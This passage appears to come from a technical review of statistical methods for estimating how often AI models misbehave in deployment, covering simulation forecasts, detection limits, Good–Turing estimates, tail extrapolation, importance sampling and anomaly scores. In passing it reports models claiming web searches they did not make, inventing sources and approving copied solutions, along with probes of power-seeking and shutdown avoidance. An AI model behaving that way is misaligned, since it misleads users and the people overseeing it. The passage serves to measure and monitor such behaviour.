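| April 20, revised forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. Both corrections made simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the team chose them to get a good result. But the comparison with challenging prompts covers only nine types, and its p-value changed by a factor of about eight between the last two versions.

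#### The 21-fold error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Over 10 million turns, that means 170 predicted cases and 3,520 real ones. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast, too low by a factor of about three.

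Chance cannot explain an error this large. Suppose the forecast came from 200,000 simulated turns, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would then mean about three cases. The exact interval for three cases has an upper limit of 8.8 cases, or 4.4 per 100,000, and the real rate was eight times higher than that limit. A binomial interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for possible differences between the test setting and the real one.

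To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment and compared the resulting rate with the real one. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and it has since changed that software. With a perfect copy of the live setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but it was calculated from the same data and has not been tested in a new forecast. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes it among the company's ways of measuring how models behave.

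#### Rates that change during a deployment

Even a perfect simulation would have to predict rates that change while a model is in use. For the typical type, rates varied more during a model's use than from one model to the next, but for the quarter of types with the largest variation, the differences between models were greater.

Such movement makes counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows. If the rate itself has a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of its average, the variance of the count is

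λ + c²λ²

instead of λ. Take c = 0.5. With an expected count of 10, the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 5.9. With an expected count of 250, it rises from 16 to 126. For common behaviour, then, changes in the rate matter far more than the luck of the draw, and collecting more data from the same week does little to improve a forecast for the next month. For a fault expected once or twice, luck is still the larger problem.

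### The detection limit for new types

The forecasts cover types of misbehaviour that already have a grader. The team also wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had introduced a type that nobody had listed, and how common such a type could be without the audit finding it. To answer the second question, the team can calculate a detection limit, which is the lowest prevalence that a sample of a given size would reveal with a stated confidence.

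Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 turns of real GPT-5.4 traffic and assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed a total chance of error of 0.05 and assumed that there were at most 10 new types. Dividing the error equally gives each type a 0.005 chance of appearing fewer than 10 times and so escaping. The chance that at least one of ten types escapes cannot be more than the sum of their separate chances, which is 0.05. The detection limit θ is then the prevalence that satisfies

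P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns) = 0.005

With the Poisson formula, the expected count has to be 20 for the chance of seeing fewer than 10 to be this small. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives θ = 0.0000286, or 0.00286%. The chance of reaching 10 occurrences falls off quickly below that:

| True prevalence per 100,000 turns | Expected count in 700,000 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
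| 2.86 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 14 | 89% |
| 1 | 7 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | about 4 in a billion |

The audit found no new type in the GPT-5.4 traffic. If its assumptions hold, any new type occurred fewer than 2.86 times per 100,000 turns during the two sampled weeks. But a type just under that limit could occur about 2,860 times in 100 million turns, and ten such types could together produce about 28,600 cases.

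Simulated data has similar limits. OpenAI says that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 50 cases in 10 million. The fault with 10 cases in 10 million is five times rarer than that, so estimating its rate before release requires extrapolating or sampling risky inputs more heavily.

#### Whether the audit would notice

The limit depends much more on how many examples the audit needs than on the assumed number of new types. Allowing for 1,000 types instead of 10 raises the limit from 2.86 to only about 3.9 per 100,000. The limit would be about 0.76 per 100,000 if the audit needed one example, and 10 per 100,000 if it needed 50.

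There is little evidence that 10 is the right number. Williams and colleagues checked the audit on calculator hacking and concluded that it would have found the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. This was one success in one attempt, on a relatively common behaviour they already knew about. An audit that found only 5% of new types would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in a single attempt, so the result cannot rule out a detection rate that low. Williams and colleagues also call the evidence limited.

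How badly the assumption could fail depends on why an audit misses examples. If it misses them independently of each other, ten examples provide good protection even when the audit is unreliable. Suppose the audit has a 20% chance of recognising each example, and recognising one is enough. It would then miss all ten with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 50% per example, that probability would fall to about 0.1%.

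But misses are often not independent. An auditing model that treats a trick as legitimate will probably approve it every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with an agent's copied solution until it was given a description of the trick. With such a blind spot, the audit could miss a type whether it appeared 10 times or 10,000, so a larger sample would not help. One way to test for blind spots is to hide examples of several unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the data and count how many kinds the audit finds. If it found all of 60 varied kinds, the rule of three would put the share it misses below 5%, at least for kinds like those.

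### The chance that the next output is of an unseen type

A detection limit applies to each new type separately. An analyst may also want the total probability of all the types that have not appeared yet, which statisticians call the missing mass. Alan Turing found a formula for estimating it while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing also had a simple argument for the formula, but Good forgot the details and the argument is lost.

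The formula, now known as the Good–Turing estimate, uses the types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose type i has probability pᵢ and the sample contains n independent outputs. The type is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

E[missing mass] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that type i appears exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because its one appearance could be at any of n places. Adding these chances gives the expected number of types seen once, N₁. Dividing by n gives

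E[N₁] / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand sides are the same except for the exponent. The number of types seen once, divided by the sample size, is therefore an estimate of the missing mass:

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

More exactly, N₁/n equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample with one output fewer. For the full sample, it is slightly too high on average, by less than 1/n. Another way to see the result is to take each output in turn and ask whether its type would have been new if all the others had come first. This is true only of types seen once, so N₁/n is the share of outputs whose type would have been new.

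If 40 types appear only once in a sample of a million outputs, the next output has an estimated 40 in a million chance, or 1 in 25,000, of being a type that is not in the sample. About 400 of the next 10 million outputs would be of such types, although some of the 400 would share a type.

Chang and colleagues also give intervals for the estimate. The margin of error for a large sample depends on N₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

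±1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

If 15 types appear twice, the margin is about 16 per million, and the interval runs from 24 to 56 per million. This formula can fail when very few types appear once or twice. If none do, it gives an interval of exactly zero, which is too confident. In simulations, Chang and colleagues got good results by switching to a Poisson interval when √(N₁ + 2N₂) is below 2. If no type appears once, the Poisson interval has an upper limit of 3.7/n, the same as for a count of zero faults.

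With this estimate, an analyst can put a probability on "some type not seen before" without being able to name or imagine the type, which weakens one version of the argument that novelty is beyond analysis. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses that results of this kind apply only to the total probability of unseen types, not to any particular type. The 40 in a million could be spread over dozens of types or many thousands, and the formula doesn't measure how harmful they are.

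#### When the estimate fails

The derivation assumes that outputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If new types came from server faults, and each fault produced a burst of ten identical outputs, every new type in the sample would appear ten times and none would appear only once. The estimate would then be zero even if a new fault occurred every day. Counting each burst as one event, or sampling only one output per server per hour, would again yield types seen only once. Chang and colleagues point to versions of the estimate for data in which each observation depends on the previous one. No version can account for a model or tool introduced after the analyst collected the sample.

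Even with independent data, the accuracy of a missing mass estimate depends on how the probabilities are distributed. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) confirms that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. But when the missing mass is very small, a small bias or chance error can make the estimate wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can keep this relative error small for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

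The most awkward choice for AI outputs is what to count as a type. Butterfly species exist before anyone counts them, but an analyst has to decide where one type of behaviour ends and another begins. Suppose the 40 types include "claims a search it did not make", "claims to have opened a file it did not open" and 28 other false claims about tools, each seen once. If the analyst merges these 30 into one type seen 30 times, only 10 types seen once remain. The estimate falls from 40 to 10 in a million, although the outputs are the same. Treating every exact wording as its own type makes nearly every long reply new and puts the estimate close to 100%, while sorting outputs only into "acceptable" and "faulty" puts it at zero as soon as each has appeared twice.

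The analyst should therefore write the rules for separating types before looking at the sample, and report the estimate for both a fine and a coarse set of categories. Someone should also check by hand the types that appear only once, because a grader can create a false type by giving a familiar fault an odd label, or remove a real one by missing a fault that appears only once. If N₁ is 40, ten mistakes of either kind would change the estimate by a quarter.

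## Extrapolate to behaviour too rare to have been sampled

If 10,000 test prompts produce no fault, the count shows only that the fault's prevalence is probably below 3 in 10,000. One prompt may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the fault and another a one-in-a-billion chance, but a count of zero doesn't reveal the difference. An analyst who measures these chances can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to a much larger number of prompts. If the chances are too small to measure directly, the analyst can make the fault artificially common and then correct for this.

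### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates events more extreme than any on record, such as a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent observations, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must be one of three. The Gumbel distribution typically arises when the tail shrinks roughly exponentially or faster, the Fréchet when the tail is heavier, as with personal wealth, and the Weibull when there is a fixed upper limit.

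A related result describes how far observations go beyond a high threshold. For most common distributions, the excess y approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. Positive ξ corresponds to the Fréchet case and negative ξ to the Weibull case. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the Gumbel case. The same distribution can be used to set alarm thresholds.

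Suppose 1% of an assistant's replies are longer than 2,000 tokens, and σ is 500 tokens. The shape then determines how common much longer replies are:

| Shape ξ | Replies over 2,500 tokens | Replies over 4,300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Fréchet) | 0.40% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 0.37% | 1 in 10,000 |
| −0.2 (Weibull) | 0.33% | 1 in 31 million |

The three curves are hard to tell apart at 2,500 tokens, where there is plenty of data, but at 4,300 tokens they differ by a factor of more than 10,000. An extrapolation therefore depends heavily on which curve shape is chosen.

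### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones and colleagues apply this theory to elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual queries produce a given behaviour. They call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It starts by converting each query's elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a valid probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

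log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and ignores the rest. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, it finds the score ψₙ that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so

−log n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−ψₙ)). The paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. The value of −log p is 13.8 at the first threshold and 9.2 at the second, so a tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5. Continuing the pattern gives:

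| Queries | −log p | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The riskiest of a million queries would produce the behaviour about once in every 15 attempts, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably find none that produces it much more often than once in 10,000. The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the sign as printed, it would give 0.986 for the first row instead of one in a million.

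The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the data. If the top-0.1% threshold were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 0.065 to 0.012. If it were 0.0003, the forecast would rise to 0.19.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the results for up to 500,000. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution, which is a normal curve for the scores, to all the queries in the test. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so that 1 means a factor of ten:

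| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 for tests of 100 queries to 1.3 for tests of 1,000.

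For safety, it matters whether a forecast is too low or too high. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But the riskiest of n new queries has a 63% chance of exceeding the one-in-n threshold, so even a perfect forecast of that threshold would be too low 63% of the time. Measured against 63% instead of 50%, the method has a stronger bias toward overestimating risk.

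Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute without generating any replies. The same information can be worded in many other ways, so the probability of one wording understates the real risk. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and searched them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. These elicitation probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred replies, which left less room for very large errors.

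The method was also fairly accurate for behaviour that users had not tried to provoke. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. For questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

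#### How far the forecasts can be trusted

The evidence covers extrapolation by a factor of up to about 1,000. In the example with 10 faults in 10 million transactions, a forecast from 10,000 test prompts would be at that limit. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would require running that many.

They justify choosing a Gumbel tail partly by analogy. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of training effort. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. They suggest testing which of the three distributions fits each dataset, but did not do so in this study.

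The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when one fails, and users find new uses for a model, so the line could stop predicting accurately even if it fitted the test queries perfectly. The method also requires someone to name a behaviour before measuring its elicitation probability. A successful forecast supports the tail reading for that behaviour, but it can't reveal kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed.

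### Importance sampling

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and small ones are expensive to measure. Estimating a probability p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p replies, or a million replies to a single prompt if p is one in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from an altered model that fails more often. Each failure then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With k replies, the estimate is

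(1/k) × Σ [P_original(reply) / P_altered(reply)], summed over the failures

Suppose a fault has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in two in the altered model, and that the alteration raises every version of the fault equally. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of 500 replies from the altered model fail, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the fault's probability in the original model. If the 500 replies came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none showed the fault.

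Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much ordinary tests miss. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the two models that the short test did not show.

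They then shifted the original models' internal activations to create versions that refused less often. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Agreement is harder to judge at the lowest rates, because 10,000 direct samples contain on average only one case of a one-in-10,000 failure.

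Estimates that need less compute also made it practical to compare different wordings of the same question. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3-in-10-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is far too small to confirm by direct sampling, but the study found that rewording changed the probability by several powers of ten for many questions. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a whole deployment, and the analyst still needs a representative sample of prompts, such as the real conversations used in deployment simulation.

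Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it may seem, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same question in both groups.

#### Favouring unusual replies gradually

Dorman and colleagues make rare replies more common without building an altered model. They sample replies according to a score φ, such as readability, with probability proportional to

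P_original(reply) × e^(−λφ)

When λ is zero, this distribution is the original model's. The further λ falls below zero, the more strongly the distribution favours high-scoring replies. Because the score depends on the whole reply, the model cannot sample from this distribution one token at a time. Instead, the method repeatedly cuts the current reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, so that over many steps replies appear in the proportions the distribution specifies. The method then combines runs with different values of λ and reweights the replies to recover their frequencies under the original model.

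They tested this on their small story-writing model to estimate how often it would write something very hard to read. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations of one story opening, but few or none had extreme scores. With about the same number of generated tokens, the new method measured frequencies orders of magnitude lower. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their full value when the runs were twice as long, so they are probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten.

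### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are increasingly severe events, and each includes the next, then

P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂)

Three steps with a probability of 10% each give a probability of one in 1,000, and each step is easy to measure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long reply. In one experiment, they sent 1,000 artificial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the reply still reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest 10% of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens, and after another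 round the threshold was 8,118. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. Sampling the same number directly would have produced about one such reply.

The result applies only to the artificial prompts, which were strings of 40 tokens drawn from a small model's vocabulary. Using a different small model to generate them could change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into severe repetition was 5% with one source of prompts and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates for comparing models under the same conditions, and say they do not measure how common a behaviour is in deployment. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval of the direct count, but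 they did not check the method at rates too low to sample directly.

Both splitting and Dorman's method need a score that rises gradually as a reply gets closer to the behaviour. Length works well because a reply must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. A false claim about a search is harder to score, since a reply either contains one or does not. The analyst would need a substitute score, such as a grader's confidence, and would need to check that it rises before the false claim appears.

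### When the altered model misses failures

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose an assistant invents a source in one reply in 10,000. Nine in ten of these invented sources are books, and the rest are web pages. An altered model invents a web page in half of its replies but a book in only one in a million.

A sample of 1,000 altered replies would then typically contain about 500 invented web pages and no books. The estimate would be about one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The weights would all be about equal, so the margin of error would look small. About one such sample in 1,000 would include an invented book with a weight of 90, which would raise the estimate to 9%, or 900 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over all possible samples, but almost all of them are too low by a factor of ten.

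Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the altered model fails at rate r, the variance of the estimate from N replies, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large when failures are scarce. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the mix of failures differs from the original mix. In the example, direct sampling has no second term, and the expression in brackets is about 10,000. The altered model reduces the first term to 1, but its second term is about 810,000. It produces 5,000 times as many failures as direct sampling, but its variance is 81 times as high.

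Drawing some replies from the original model partly fixes this. If a tenth of the sample comes from that model and the weights are calculated from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the wild overestimates, but 100 replies from the original model would still have less than a 1% chance of including an invented book.

#### Evidence from code

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show the same problem in real failures. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code. Training lowers the probability of insecure code, so they reversed its effect on the token probabilities and continued past the starting point until insecure code became common:

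log P_α = log P_before + α × (log P_before − log P_after) + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the model after training, setting it to 0 gives the model before training, and larger values make insecure code more common. From one batch of 1,024 outputs sampled at a high α, the researchers estimated the real model's failure rate in two ways. The first used importance weights. The second assumed that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α and extrapolated back to the real model. The researchers calculated the slope from how quickly the probability of each sampled failure changed with α.

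The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count in 37 of 41 cases, with rates as low as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling was often more accurate when the failures took a single form, but it could fail badly when they took several. On one coding task, the altered model's failures included none of the insecure programs found by direct sampling. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the direct count (95% interval 0.8% to 2.0%), and a second version of the method gave 1.6%. The straight-line estimate was 131% of the direct count.

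Comparing the two estimates is a useful check, because a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both can be far too low. On another task, the straight-line estimate was 12% of the direct count and the importance sampling estimate was 4%. The straight-line estimate can also be too high, and was once five times the direct count.

#### Checking estimates at one in a billion

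At much lower rates, direct counts are no longer available for comparison, because measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% would take about 100 billion replies. Yang and colleagues avoided the need for direct counts by choosing simple events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. At each step, the model's token probabilities give the chance that the word comes next, even in a reply where it never appears. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears, then averaging the totals over many replies, gives an accurate reference value for events as rare as one in a billion.

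Their method trains the altered model to make the event more likely while penalising it for moving too far from the original. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 replies to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for these events. For a more common event, three words appearing in order with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, training made it about 59 times less efficient than direct sampling.

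The same study tested Dorman's method on these word events. The method was accurate at moderate rates but found no events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computing power than the new method. A search that rewrites one reply at a time can get stuck far from an isolated type of failure.

These were favourable conditions for the new method, because the probability of the word itself served as the training signal. A complex failure, such as an agent deleting important data, has no such signal. Yang and colleagues suggest training on a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. If the training signal doesn't cover one of the ways the failure can happen, the altered model may hardly ever fail in that way, and the weights in the sample may not show that anything is missing.

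An outside auditor has fewer options than a developer. The methods in Dorman et al. and Eshra et al. need only a model's replies, while the other sampling methods need its weights or its full token probabilities.

All of these methods also depend on identifying failures accurately. The word events and the coding tasks used exact rules or automatic tests, but many behaviours require a grader. If a grader wrongly flags one normal reply in 100,000, a fault that occurs once in a million replies will appear to occur about 11 times in a million. More efficient sampling would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

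## Score how unusual each output is

An anomaly score needs only a baseline, whereas extrapolation and importance sampling both start with a named behaviour. An analyst can sort 10 million transactions by score and read the highest-scoring ones first. Detectors differ in how they measure distance from the baseline, and each tends to miss some kinds of fault.

### Scores from a few features

The simplest score uses one feature, such as the length of a reply. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but a single extreme value inflates both. The robust z-score uses medians instead:

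robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data follow a normal distribution.

Suppose eight replies have 180, 190, 200 and so on up to 250 tokens, and a ninth has 5,000. The ninth reply's ordinary z-score is only 2.7, because it raises the standard deviation to about 1,600. The median is 220 and the MAD is 20, so its robust z-score is 161. The formula fails if more than half the values are identical, since the MAD is then zero. For example, if most replies have no repeated phrases, the analyst has to set a limit on the number of repeated phrases directly.

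#### When only the combination is odd

Two features can each look normal while their combination does not. The Mahalanobis distance D allows for how features usually vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the output's list of features, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

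D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a research assistant opens 10 web pages per question on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and cites 8 sources, with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is 0.9, because answers that draw on more pages usually cite more sources. One reply cites 11 sources after opening only 4 pages. Each number is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, and about one reply in seven is at least that far out on either feature. Taken together, they give

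D² = (1.5² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.5²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 8.55 / 0.19 = 45

If the assistant had opened 16 pages and cited 11 sources, D² would be 2.4. For two normally distributed features, the chance of exceeding a given D² is e^(−D²/2), which is about 30% for 2.4 and one in 6 billion for 45. Real counts don't follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, so the second figure is only a sign that the reply is very unusual. The model may have invented some of its sources.

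The covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate as features are added. An embedding with 1,024 numbers has more than 500,000 distinct variances and covariances, and the matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than features. A common remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one.

#### Isolating a point by random cuts

An isolation forest needs no covariance matrix. The algorithm picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value of it, and repeats this within each part until every point is alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. The score averages the number of splits h over many such trees:

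score = 2^(−h / c(n))

The constant c(n) is the average number of splits needed to isolate one of n points, about 10.2 for 256 points. A point that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only four splits scores 0.76. The method is fast and works well with features on different scales. Because each split uses only one feature, it is less suited to the reply with 4 pages and 11 sources, where neither number is unusual by itself.

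### Scores from embeddings

Normal traffic contains many separate groups, such as code, recipes and legal questions, so an output's distance from a single average is a poor measure of how unusual it is. A nearest-neighbour detector instead scores an output by the distance from its embedding to the k-th closest embedding in the baseline. If k is 3, as in the benchmark by Xiao and Fan, one or two copies of a fault in the baseline cannot make the next copy look normal.

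Some groups are more tightly packed than others. If coding replies typically lie 0.1 apart and stories 0.5 apart, a distance of 0.4 is odd for a coding reply and ordinary for a story. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing densities:

LOF(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x

The density around a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. To keep very small distances from dominating, the method replaces each distance with the neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. The coding reply would have a LOF of about 4, and the story would have a LOF of about 1, which is usual for normal points.

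A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the baseline. It maps the data into a space with many more dimensions and looks for the plane that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. With the usual choice of mapping, the anomaly score is

score = b − Σ αᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each term measures how similar x is to a baseline example xᵢ. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b, and most weights end up at zero. The analyst sets γ, which controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and also sets a limit on the share of the baseline that may fall outside the boundary.

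An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input x into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. The score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A network trained on normal data should rebuild abnormal data badly, but a flexible network sometimes rebuilds it well, so the anomaly gets a low score and is missed.

#### How these detectors compare on text

Xiao and Fan tested ten general-purpose detectors with 33 kinds of embedding on 12 text datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors:

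| Detector | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice among the top four detectors, and neural networks had no clear advantage over older methods. The results in the right-hand column are optimistic because they use the embedding that performed best on the test data, which a team without labelled faults could not identify.

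The anomalies in the datasets are also very different from rare faults. They made up 12% to 63% of the test texts, and most were whole categories, such as emails from other senders. Nearest-neighbour scores did well on encyclopedia entries from different categories, averaging 0.84 to 0.95, but averaged only 0.57 on a set of film reviews where positive reviews were normal and negative ones anomalous. Positive and negative reviews cover the same subject in much the same style, as correct and incorrect answers often do.

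### The trouble with low likelihood

For a language model, the most obvious score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), often divided by the number of tokens. A high score means the model assigned the text a low probability. Versions of this idea go back at least to 1994, and it seems to follow directly from defining anomalies as points of low density.

In image models, however, it failed badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They scored each image by the average number of bits needed for each of its 3,072 pixel values, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers only 2.389, a gap of about 3,300 bits per image. On a logarithmic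 average, the model gave a house-number image a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

The same thing happened with three kinds of model, including one that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. It did not work in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not prefer the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the effect as strongest when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning from a different source than the baseline.)

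#### Typical samples lie away from the peak

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests an explanation based on the geometry of high dimensions. In a normal distribution with d independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the density is highest at the centre, but a random sample usually lies about √d away from it.

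With 1,024 dimensions, √d is 32, and about 99.5% of samples lie between 30 and 34 from the centre. The exact centre has the highest likelihood, with a density e⁵¹² times that at a distance of 32, but a sample there would be extremely unusual because there is so little volume near the centre. The volume within a distance r grows in proportion to r¹⁰²⁴, so moving outward adds volume faster than the density falls until r reaches about 32.

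Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed a test that treats unusually high likelihood as suspicious too. For a batch of M outputs, the score is

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

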